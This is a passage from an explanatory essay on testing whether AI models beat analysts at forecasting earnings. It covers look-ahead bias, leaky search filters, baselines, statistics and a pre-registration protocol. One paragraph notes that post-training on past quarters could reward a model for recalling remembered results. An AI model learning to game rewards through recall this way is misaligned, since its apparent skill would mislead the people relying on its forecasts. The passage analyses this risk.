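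*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes the 4-billion-parameter version. It comes close to ordinary models of similar size on tests of language and common sense, but trails on several tasks. Share portfolios built from its reading did nearly as well as those built with models trained on later data, which means that, for this use, most of the apparent profit did not depend on hindsight. This result can't show how a frontier model would have forecast EPS in 2019, because no frontier model with a 2019 cutoff exists.

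Other parts of a forecasting system also need to be checked for hindsight. Many systems use a second model, called an encoder, to search thousands of transcripts for relevant passages. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) argues that an encoder trained on later text can bring hindsight back in through the passages it chooses. The paper measures this effect by replacing the encoder available at the time with a later one and checking how much the score changes.

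A cheaper approach keeps the ordinary model, estimates what a prompt makes it recall, and removes that from its answer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes one such method, which cut inflated trading returns by up to 67.1%. Nobody can check whether the corrected answer matches what a model without that memory would have forecast, so the objection that skill can't be identified still applies. *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis* (Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza, 2025) found negligible bias in smaller models and in finer-grained data, so small models may need no correction.

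### Testing after the cutoff

Testing a model only on quarters after its training cutoff avoids the memory problem without extra training, but there are few such quarters. For a model with a cutoff in early 2026, three quarterly reporting seasons had passed by December, and its maker will have replaced it several times by the time ten have passed.

Researchers often compromise by reporting a long historical test and adding a short one after the training cutoff as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider this invalid when the second test is small. If a model scores 60% on 10,000 old forecasts and 60% on 200 new ones, the second figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The model's true accuracy after the cutoff could be 54%, with memory accounting for the other six points of its historical score, and the second test would be too small to reveal the drop. The real margin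 is wider because companies that report in the same quarter face the same economy, so their results are not independent.

Some evidence from trading suggests that memory matters around earnings. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested language-model agents that traded shares of large companies before earnings announcements, using only information public at the time. After accounting for trading costs, it reached the conclusion in its title. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) used only models released after its historical data ended, so any of them might have known the outcomes. The researchers therefore masked the data, measured how often the models still identified the company, and committed in advance to a second test on news from after the models' release.

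Memory is also a practical problem for Samaya, which wants to improve models' earnings forecasts through post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its main body of text. Samaya has published a research note called *What models remember about earnings*. Past quarters are the natural training material because their results are known. But a model that already remembers a result can be rewarded for recalling it, and it would then learn to rely on recall, which can't help it forecast the next quarter.

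### Other ways the future gets in

A model with no memory of a quarter can still find the result if it can search the web. Search services offer date filters, but *ForecastGym* (2026), which tests models on forecasting events, found that they let later pages through. Tavily attached no dates to its results, so nobody could audit its filter. Exa removed pages dated after the cutoff but kept undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. The leaked pages were mostly final scores, earnings releases and notes on product updates. With Exa's filtered results, Google's Gemini got a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model, or even the prediction market, got with evidence collected live.

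Corrected accounts can also leak later information into a test. Suppose a company announces EPS of $1.00 for 2022 and corrects it to $0.80 a year later. A database that keeps only the latest figure will give the model $0.80 as an input to a forecast dated early 2023, when the published figure was still $1.00. A test that uses this database will also count an analyst's forecast of $1.00 as wrong, even though it matched the company's announcement. Models can also mix versions in their memory. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's figures for economic growth blended the first published number with later revisions, whichever of the two they asked for.

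Consensus figures can also change after earnings are announced. If a data firm later decides that one analyst used a different definition of earnings and drops that forecast, the consensus stored for that quarter is no longer the one investors saw. Share splits can erase the difference between the consensus and actual earnings. If the consensus was $0.54 and the company earned $0.56, a 20-for-1 split like Amazon's in 2022 turns these into 2.7 and 2.8 cents, and a database that rounds to the nearest cent will show 3 cents for both. A tester needs copies of the consensus saved at the time, such as the snapshots that S&P Global keeps.

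Some leaks are easy to overlook. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), on predicting whether company takeovers will go through, warns that vendors' hidden instructions to a model can contain current facts, such as the name of the US president. The study excluded news feeds and the open web to avoid leaks from later pages. It also notes that documents mentioning share prices give a model a hint of what the market expects. That isn't look-ahead bias if the price was public on the forecast date, but some of the model's apparent skill then comes from investors' judgment.

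### What recording forecasts in advance solves

If a forecaster submits a forecast before the company reports, the result can't be in the training data, the search index or a corrected database, because no one outside the company has it yet. The tester doesn't need to know the model's training cutoff, mask anything or trust the vendor. So memory of the quarter can't explain any of Samaya's 40 wins. The model can still use what it remembers of earlier quarters, such as how often a company beats its own guidance, but analysts have that knowledge too.

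The result must still be unknown when the model makes its forecast. Some companies publish preliminary figures days or weeks before the full report, and a model forecasting in between could look them up. *ForecastGym* saves the documents that a model read so that testers can rerun the forecast later with the same evidence. By then a newer model may have seen the outcome in training, so the rerun is a fair test only for models whose training ended before the result came out.

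Recording forecasts doesn't fix a weak benchmark, since the shifted consensus can win a live test as easily as a historical one. A forecaster who runs ten systems can also still publicise only the best, unless all ten are on record. Live evidence also accumulates slowly. The Fortune test covered a single quarter, while a historical test could have covered fifty in an afternoon.

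## What a convincing test would need

"AI forecasts earnings better than Wall Street" can mean at least five things. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to demonstrate.

| The model is... | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| closer than the consensus more often than not | Forecasts on record before the results |
| more accurate than a shifted consensus | The size of the errors, and a shift chosen in advance |
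| more accurate than analysts with the same information at the same moment | Analyst forecasts from the same day and the same documents |
| better than investors' own expectations | Share-price reactions to hundreds of announcements |
| better than human experts at forecasting generally | Questions on many subjects, which people and models answer at the same time |

### Forty wins in 50

If Samaya and the consensus were equally likely to be closer at each company, and the results were independent, Samaya would win 40 or more times out of 50 about once in 84,000 tries. Such luck is very unlikely to explain the result, so the easiest claim holds for these companies in this quarter.

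An equal chance is a low standard, though, when most companies beat the consensus. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, makes the general point that even a perfect record is unimpressive on a question like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Shifting the consensus up by a tiny amount wins about as often as companies beat it, which for EPS has been 78% of the time. A rule with a 78% chance of winning at each company gets 40 or more wins out of 50 about 44% of the time. With a 75% chance, closer to the recent beat rate for revenue, it does so 26% of the time.

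The 40 wins also leave Samaya's true win rate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 67% to 89%. The true rate could therefore be lower than the tiny shift's usual win rate or clearly higher.

A much larger test could separate a model that wins 80% of the time from a rule that wins 75%. The number of companies it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 440

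The 0.05 is the gap between the two win rates. The 1.645 gives the test at most a 5% chance of crediting a model that is no better than the rule, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a model whose true win rate is 80%. Both values are conventional, and stricter ones would raise the required sample size.

### Companies in one season are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each company's result is independent, but companies that report in the same fortnight are affected by the same economy, dollar exchange rate and oil price. If analysts underestimate how much expensive oil will help producers, a model that gets this one thing right can beat them on every oil company in the test. The score would then include several wins from one correct prediction.

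Statisticians adjust for this using ρ, the correlation between any two companies' results in the same season, where a result is whether the model won or lost. At ρ = 0 the results are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the model wins on every company or loses on every company.

effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With m = 50 companies and a seemingly negligible ρ = 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 50 companies then provide as much information as 14 or 15 independent ones, and the confidence interval for Samaya's win rate widens to about 55% to 93%. The probability of winning at least 12 out of 15 by coin toss is about 1 in 57, which is still low but much higher than 1 in 84,000.

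Nobody knows ρ for Samaya's wins, and the 0.05 is only an assumption. Beat rates give a rough idea of a realistic value. If about 450 companies beat or missed independently, their beat rate would vary by less than two percentage points from season to season. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, it varied by about five points around an average of 82%. That implies a ρ of about 0.014, though the data cover only five quarters, one of them incomplete. A model's wins could be more correlated than beats because one model applies the same assumptions to every company.

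| Companies in one season | Effective number if ρ = 0.014 | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 14 |
| 500 | 63 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 70 | 20 |

The effective number in one season can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many companies report. Testing Samaya on the whole S&P 500 last October would have increased the number of companies tenfold but the effective number by far less, so the rest can only come from more seasons. Reaching 440 effective companies would take about seven seasons of 500 companies at the lower correlation, and 23 seasons, or nearly six years, at the higher one. Vendors replace their models much faster than that, so a test this long would measure the vendor's record across several models.

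### Comparing errors directly

A quicker test of skill than comparing two win rates against the consensus is to score the model, company by company, against the consensus plus a fixed amount. That amount should equal the median surprise, so that results fall above the shifted consensus as often as below it and no other fixed shift can win more than half the time. If the amount were only a tenth of a cent, a program that added two tenths would win at almost every company that beat the consensus, without using any information about the companies. A model that wins 60% of the time against the median-shifted consensus must therefore be doing something other than adding a constant, and detecting that takes only about 150 independent companies.

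The median has to come from past quarters, so it may be wrong for the current one. In a quarter when nearly all companies beat estimates by more than usual, a merely optimistic model would win again. That is another reason to run the test over several earnings seasons.

To compare the size of two forecasters' errors, economists usually use the Diebold–Mariano test, named after Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who published it in 1995. For each company, the tester calculates the model's advantage:

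d = rival's error − model's error

The test statistic is the average advantage divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would jump around by chance:

DM = average of d ÷ standard error of that average

If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the statistic falls between about −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of large tests.

The five companies with published figures in Roberts illustrate the arithmetic. As a percentage of the actual result, Samaya's advantage over the consensus was 0.7 points at Verizon, 1.8 at UPS, 5.2 at Palantir, 9.4 at Permian Resources and −4.5 at Yum Brands. The average is 2.5 points and the standard error is 2.3, so the statistic is about 1.1. Samaya beat the consensus at four of the five companies, but five companies chosen because they were notable can't establish an advantage of this size. Including the other 45 could raise the statistic a lot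 or barely change it.

Diebold and Mariano designed the test for a series of forecasts over time, and their standard error allows for errors that persist from one period to the next. Including many companies from the same season requires a further adjustment, and a simple one is to average the advantage within each season and treat each season as a single observation. Suppose a model's average advantage in each of eight seasons is 0.6, 0.4, −0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.2 points (invented numbers). The overall average is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.11, which gives a statistic of 2.6. With only eight observations, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.4, so this model would pass even though analysts were more accurate in two of the seasons.

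### Scoring what the model adds

A forecast that starts from the analyst consensus needs a further check, because much of its accuracy comes from that consensus. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with people on questions about future events, has the same problem. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the platform's current price, which is other people's estimate of the probability.

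Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a program would score on ForecastBench by submitting the market price unchanged. On the benchmark's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. Copying the price scores 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The 68.1 alone would suggest considerable skill, but the models would have scored higher by copying the price.

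Of the 527 forecasters with enough finished questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests at once. Without that correction, about two forecasters with no advantage would be expected to seem to have one by luck. An AI system from Cassi and the median forecast of a group of expert human forecasters came close to doing significantly better. Dominus gives these two results more weight than if they had been found by searching all 527 entries, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis.

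For earnings, copying the consensus is the equivalent of copying the price, and a model that does so has an error ratio of exactly 1. A stricter benchmark would use the shifted consensus. One of Wall Street Arena's Apple forecasts closely resembles that rule. Claude Opus listed Apple's earlier surprises of 3.9% and 1.7%, cited a "consistent beat pattern", and forecast EPS 1.1% above the consensus. It also said that share buybacks were shrinking Apple's share count faster than analysts assumed. We can't tell from one forecast which of these mattered. Running the model again without the consensus and the past surprises would help. ForecastBench makes a similar comparison by giving its baseline models the same questions with and without the price.

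### Analysts with the same information

A model that forecasts earnings the day before the results has an advantage over the analyst consensus, which may include forecasts several weeks old. To remove this advantage, a tester could run the model each time an analyst publishes a forecast, using only documents that were public at that moment, and compare the two errors. With these pairs, the tester could also check whether the model's lead grows as analysts' forecasts age, as it would if the lead came mainly from newer information. For a comparison with the consensus just before the results, the tester would need to average only recently updated forecasts.

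Whether the model and the analysts should have the same information depends on what the test is for. A test of whether investors should rely on the model or on analysts should let the analysts use their private research and their calls with management, since investors benefit from that information. If the aim is to learn which of them reasons better, both should work from the same documents, which requires an experiment with analysts who agree to take part.

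Such an experiment could also get around analysts' reluctance to publish what they think by collecting their forecasts anonymously and paying them for accuracy. If Samaya beat the published consensus but lost to the same analysts' private forecasts, its lead would come from the pressures on published forecasts, as Roberts and the low-bar critics both expect. If it beat the private forecasts too, the claim that the model reads the evidence better would be far more convincing.

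### Investors' expectations

Investors may already expect what the model forecasts, and whisper numbers and buy-side forecasts are too scarce to settle the matter. Share prices allow a more direct test. The tester takes the model's departure from the consensus, which is on record before the announcement, and checks whether it predicts how the share will move:

return = a + b × (model's forecast − consensus) + unexplained part

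If investors already expected what the model forecast, b should be about zero, even if the model is much more accurate than the consensus.

Testing whether a model's forecasts predict returns takes a lot of data. In the Polymarket data from Gómez-Cram and colleagues, the surprise against the consensus had a correlation of only 0.19 with returns. Suppose a model's departures from the consensus have a correlation of 0.5 with the surprises that follow, which would be very good. Their correlation with returns would then be about 0.09 at best, and detecting that takes roughly 700 independent announcements. If investors already had half of the model's information, the test would need about four times as many.

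### Which results get published

Samaya approached Roberts in October, before the season began, so it could not have chosen this quarter after seeing the results. Fortune also set the number of companies at 50 beforehand, so no one could choose to end the test when the results looked good. Samaya won on the first four companies, lost on the next two, and won on 36 of the remaining 44.

Selection could still have helped Samaya in other ways. It chose the companies jointly with Fortune, and a startup that has tested its system privately knows where the system does well. If Samaya already knew in October that its system tends to lose on very big, heavily researched companies, it had a reason to prefer others, though the list included Amazon and Google. Each company also had only one forecast, for either EPS or revenue. A vendor that has made both forecasts and can influence which one counts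 could choose the one it is more confident about. Roberts does not explain who chose between EPS and revenue.

A larger problem is that readers never hear about some tests. Suppose four startups each test a system on 50 companies, and each system is no better than a rule that wins 75% of the time. The chance that at least one startup gets 40 or more wins is about 70%. That startup would get the attention, while the others would have little reason to mention their results. This selection can easily make an ordinary rule look special, though it can't plausibly produce 40 wins from coin tosses.

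Vendors' own benchmarks deserve the same caution. In July, Samaya AI (2026) released FrontierFinance, a public benchmark for AI agents that do investment work, and reported that its own system outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that builds a test around the work its product does is likely to do well on it, even if it acts in good faith. The result may well be right, though, and others can check it because the benchmark is public.

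### A protocol

A test that avoided most of these problems could work like this:

1. An independent scorer draws 500 companies at random before the first season, half of them small, and fixes the exact measure for each one.
2. The vendor registers every system it wants to test. A system that does badly stays in the published results.
3. Before each company reports, the vendor sends its forecasts to the scorer and publishes a hash of them through a service that dates it independently.
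4. Each system makes a blind forecast and an anchored one. For the blind version, the scorer removes analysts' figures from the documents, including those in news previews.
5. The scorer collects analysts' forecasts at the same deadline and also calculates a consensus from those updated in the past few days.
6. Simple rivals enter on the same terms. They include the consensus plus the median past surprise, the consensus plus each company's own average past surprise, and a small statistical model that uses only the accounts.
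7. The test runs for at least eight seasons, and continues until it has included a downturn.
8. The scorer publishes all the forecasts, along with a main measure that everyone agreed on before the start.

If ρ is 0.014, eight seasons of 500 companies would provide about as much information as 500 independent companies, enough to distinguish an 80% win rate from 75%. If ρ is 0.05, they would provide only as much as about 150, which is still enough for the direct comparison with the shifted consensus. The vendor would pay little for the extra forecasts. The main burdens would be the scorer's work and the two-year wait.

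Including small companies would test Raghu's explanation for Samaya's losses, since banks do little private research on such companies. Including a downturn would be harder. The beat rate has been at least 74% in each of the latest five quarters, so a system that adjusts its forecasts upward has lost little accuracy by doing so. When a recession starts, many companies miss at once, and the same adjustment moves forecasts in the wrong direction. Ye also found that analysts do best against machine-learning programs at such times. A system that had learned only that companies usually beat forecasts would then lose heavily, while one that could spot bad news early would gain an advantage. If no recession comes for years, a sharp fall in a single sector could serve as a weaker test.

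### Forecasting in general

Supporters of the broadest claim, that AI now forecasts better than human experts in general, can point to contests unrelated to Wall Street. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) nevertheless called such tournaments closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen and had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete.

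Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as this summer's would appear about 93% of the time, so the result is a tie. The tie applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. Four professionals individually finished above every bot.

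ForecastBench, the benchmark on which copying a price scores so well, compares AI with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people who had shown unusual skill at predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July. By October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). An ordinary person's forecast averaged 62.8.

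The people and the models answered different questions, however. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, while the AI systems are answering new questions now. The institute adjusts statistically for the difference in difficulty, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects with some justification that the 2024 group also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method.

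Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations listed market-based trackers as a main input. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs". An earnings model that stays near the consensus could have the same problem, although the consensus should be easier to beat than the market because its bias is well known.

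That bias is the main reason skill at forecasting earnings need not carry over. Superforecasters and traders in betting markets are trying to be right, while analysts also have to keep clients, companies and their own banks happy. Learning how much to add to a company's guidance doesn't help a model predict an election or a ceasefire. Earnings also have years of comparable figures and a fixed publication date, which few political events have. On ForecastBench, AI systems matched superforecasters on questions generated from data series before one outranked them on questions from prediction platforms. The institute considers the platform questions a better test of human-like judgment because many of them concern one-off events.

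Success in the general contests doesn't necessarily extend to other questions either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse a year ago on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Investors often ask conditional questions, such as what a retailer will earn if tariffs rise. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new test of such questions.

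Some general forecasting skill probably transfers to earnings. Metaculus's spring contest included a question about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a number that car analysts also forecast. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can do a week of human research in half an hour, and describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. A model could research a company's suppliers and customers the same way before the company reports earnings. A system that leads both in forecasting tournaments and against the analysts' consensus would be better evidence of general skill than one that has only beaten the consensus, but each win would still need a baseline suited to its subject.
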